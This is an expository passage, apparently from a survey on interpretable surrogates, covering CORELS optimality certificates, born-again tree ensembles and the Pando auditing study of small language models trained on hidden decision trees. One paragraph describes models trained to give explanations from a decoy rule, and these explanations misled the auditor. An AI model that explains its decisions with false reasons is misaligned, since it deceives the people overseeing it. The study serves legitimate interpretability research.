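Suppose Angelino and colleagues' CORELS, with a penalty of 0.02 per rule, finds a three-rule list that disagrees with the black box on 10% of the training cases, and certifies it as optimal. Its objective is 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16, and no list from the same pool of rules can score lower. Any other list with at most three rules must therefore disagree on at least 10% of the cases, and a five-rule list on at least 6%. If 10% is too much, the user knows that the cause is the rule pool or the shortness of the list, not the search. With a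 poor CART surrogate, the cause could also be CART's greedy search.

The certificate would not show that the list uses the black box's features, because another list with the same objective could use different ones.

The proof might also take longer for a surrogate than for a rival model. On the re-arrest data, the bound that helped CORELS most relied on people with identical features but different outcomes. A black box normally gives people with identical features the same prediction, so the bound contributes nothing if the list uses the same features as the black box. It helps only when the list uses coarser features, such as age bands, that group people who get different predictions from the black box.

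In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) find the smallest single tree guaranteed to make the same predictions as a forest on every possible input. They borrowed the term "born-again" from Breiman and Shang, whose trees only approximate the forest.

The method works because a forest has a finite number of cut-offs, which divide the input space into boxes, and the forest's prediction is constant inside each box. The algorithm looks for the best tree for a block of neighbouring boxes by trying every cut-off that divides the block and combining the best trees for the two parts. If all the boxes in a block have the same prediction, the block becomes a leaf.

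The number of blocks grows quickly. Five features with nine cut-offs each give 100,000 boxes and about 500 million blocks. Vidal and colleagues therefore used bounds to skip many of the blocks, and found optimal trees for many datasets of practical interest. Finding an optimal tree is NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree matches a forest everywhere.

An exact copy always makes the same predictions as the forest, but it must also reproduce every quirk of the forest, even on inputs that no real person would have. The combinatorial-optimisation survey suggests requiring an exact match only on plausible inputs, which could allow a smaller tree.

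### Black boxes with a hidden tree inside

Nobody has a definitive list of the features behind each decision of an ordinary forest or neural network. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Pando* by training 720 small language models to follow randomly chosen decision trees. Each model read ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and answered yes or no. Its tree used one to four of the fields.

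An auditor, the language model GPT-5.1, then had to work out the rule from a model's answers to ten inputs, sometimes with the output of one tool for examining the model. The auditor wrote down a rule, and a second language model applied it to 90 new inputs. Zhong and colleagues scored both the predictions and whether the rule named the right fields. The field score is an F1, so it is high only if the rule names most of the deciding fields and few others.

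These are the results for models that had no training in explaining themselves:

| Extra help for the auditor | Correct predictions | Field score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching, a refinement of gradients | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradients, which measure the output's sensitivity to each field | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| The model's own continuation after "because" | 76.4% | 65.7% |
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
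| Sparse autoencoders, which split internal activity into labelled features | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens, which reads middle layers as if they were the output | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing, which maps influences between internal features | 73.3% | 60.2% |

Only the two gradient methods clearly helped to find the deciding fields. To see why, Zhong and colleagues looked at the importance scores that several of the tools gave each field. Whether a field was in the hidden tree explained 56% of the variation in the scores from relevance patching, 19% for gradients, and about 2% or less for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whatever the rule.

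A simple baseline predicted nearly as well as the gradient methods. It sampled decision trees that fitted the ten answers and took a majority vote among them, without looking inside the model or using a language model. Its predictions were right 77.1% of the time, and its field score was 68.0%. It had an advantage because it assumed that the hidden rule was a tree, which an auditor of a real system could not know.

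Zhong and colleagues trained some of the models to give true reasons for their answers and others to give reasons from a decoy rule that used entirely different fields. Asking the models that gave true reasons was the best method of all, with 81.8% correct predictions. Asking the models that gave decoy reasons led to 73.1%, below the 75.0% the auditor got without asking.

Identifying the fields that decide a model's output was not enough to predict that output. For trees with four fields, relevance patching raised the field score from 34% to 57%, but accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%. A complete tree of depth four has 15 questions, and ten answers cannot determine all their cut-offs. By contrast, RuleFit's surrogate for the exclusive-or forest matched the predictions but missed the features.

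Auditing a real system would usually be harder, because the hidden rules here were short, the fields had names, and the models had only about two billion parameters. But Zhong and colleagues chose the ten inputs at random. An auditor who chose them deliberately, as Bastani and colleagues' algorithm does when it generates artificial patients for a particular branch, might recover more of the deeper trees.
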